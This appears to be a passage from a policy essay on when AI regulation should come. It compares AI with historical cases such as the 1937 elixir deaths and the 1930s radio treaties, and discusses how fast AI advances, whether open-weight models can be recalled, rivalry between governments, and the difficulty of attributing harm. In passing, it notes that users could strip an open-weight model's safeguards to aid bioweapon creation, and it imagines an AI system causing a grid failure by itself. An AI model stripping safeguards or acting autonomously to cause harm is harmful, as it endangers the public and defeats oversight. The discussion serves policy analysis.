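AI changes faster than the technologies in the earlier cases, and evidence about it goes out of date quickly. According to the California report of June 2025, most experts agreed that AI models could not carry out programming projects lasting several days on their own. By late 2026 they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report also noted that evidence on AI's usefulness for making biological weapons had grown since its draft three months earlier, and cited a model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists. By contrast, the medicines covered by the drug law of 1938 did not become much more powerful during the five years Congress took to pass it.

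The speed of AI development makes waiting riskier, but it also makes detailed rules, such as the thresholds in California's vetoed bill, go out of date sooner. It is therefore a better argument for giving a regulator the power to update its rules than for writing precise limits into a statute.

Some AI harm may also be impossible to reverse. Inspectors could collect the poisonous elixir in 1937, but nobody could recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy it. In Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell says that users could remove such a model's safeguards and use it to create biological weapons. Because the software can't be contained after release, he suggests building a security lock into the chips that run it. A censor in 1485 could not recall every printed book either, but a forbidden translation of the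 Gospels could not help a reader make a biological weapon. A rule made after an open-weight model is released can't stop it from spreading, as an earlier rule could have. Companies that run their models only on their own computers can still withdraw them, so the argument for acting early is weaker for those models.

Germany and Britain were competing over radio when they negotiated in Berlin, but each gained from an agreement because every country's ships needed other countries' shore stations. Wilkinson and colleagues describe governments that see advanced AI as a prize that would give the winner an advantage its rivals could never match. That situation is closer to 1936, when Germany refused to join the broadcasting treaty. Governments also judge a breach by who commits it. Chesterman notes that many have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with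 its cause. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to doubt that a global treaty will come soon, with or without a crisis. It is a weaker reason to doubt national rules, since China has regulated its own chatbots since 2023 while competing with the United States.

The last difference is that people may not be able to tell what caused the harm. In the 1920s anyone with a radio could hear two stations interfering, and in 1937 doctors traced the deaths to one company's medicine within weeks. If a power grid failed after a cyberattack, investigators would have to work out whether an AI system had acted by itself, a person had used one, or ordinary malware had done the damage. Governments took months to formally attribute the WannaCry attack to a group linked to North Korea. AI companies hold most of the records investigators would need. Unless a law already requires the companies to keep those records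 and hand them over, investigators may never establish that AI was responsible, and the disaster would then be unlikely to lead to a law about AI.
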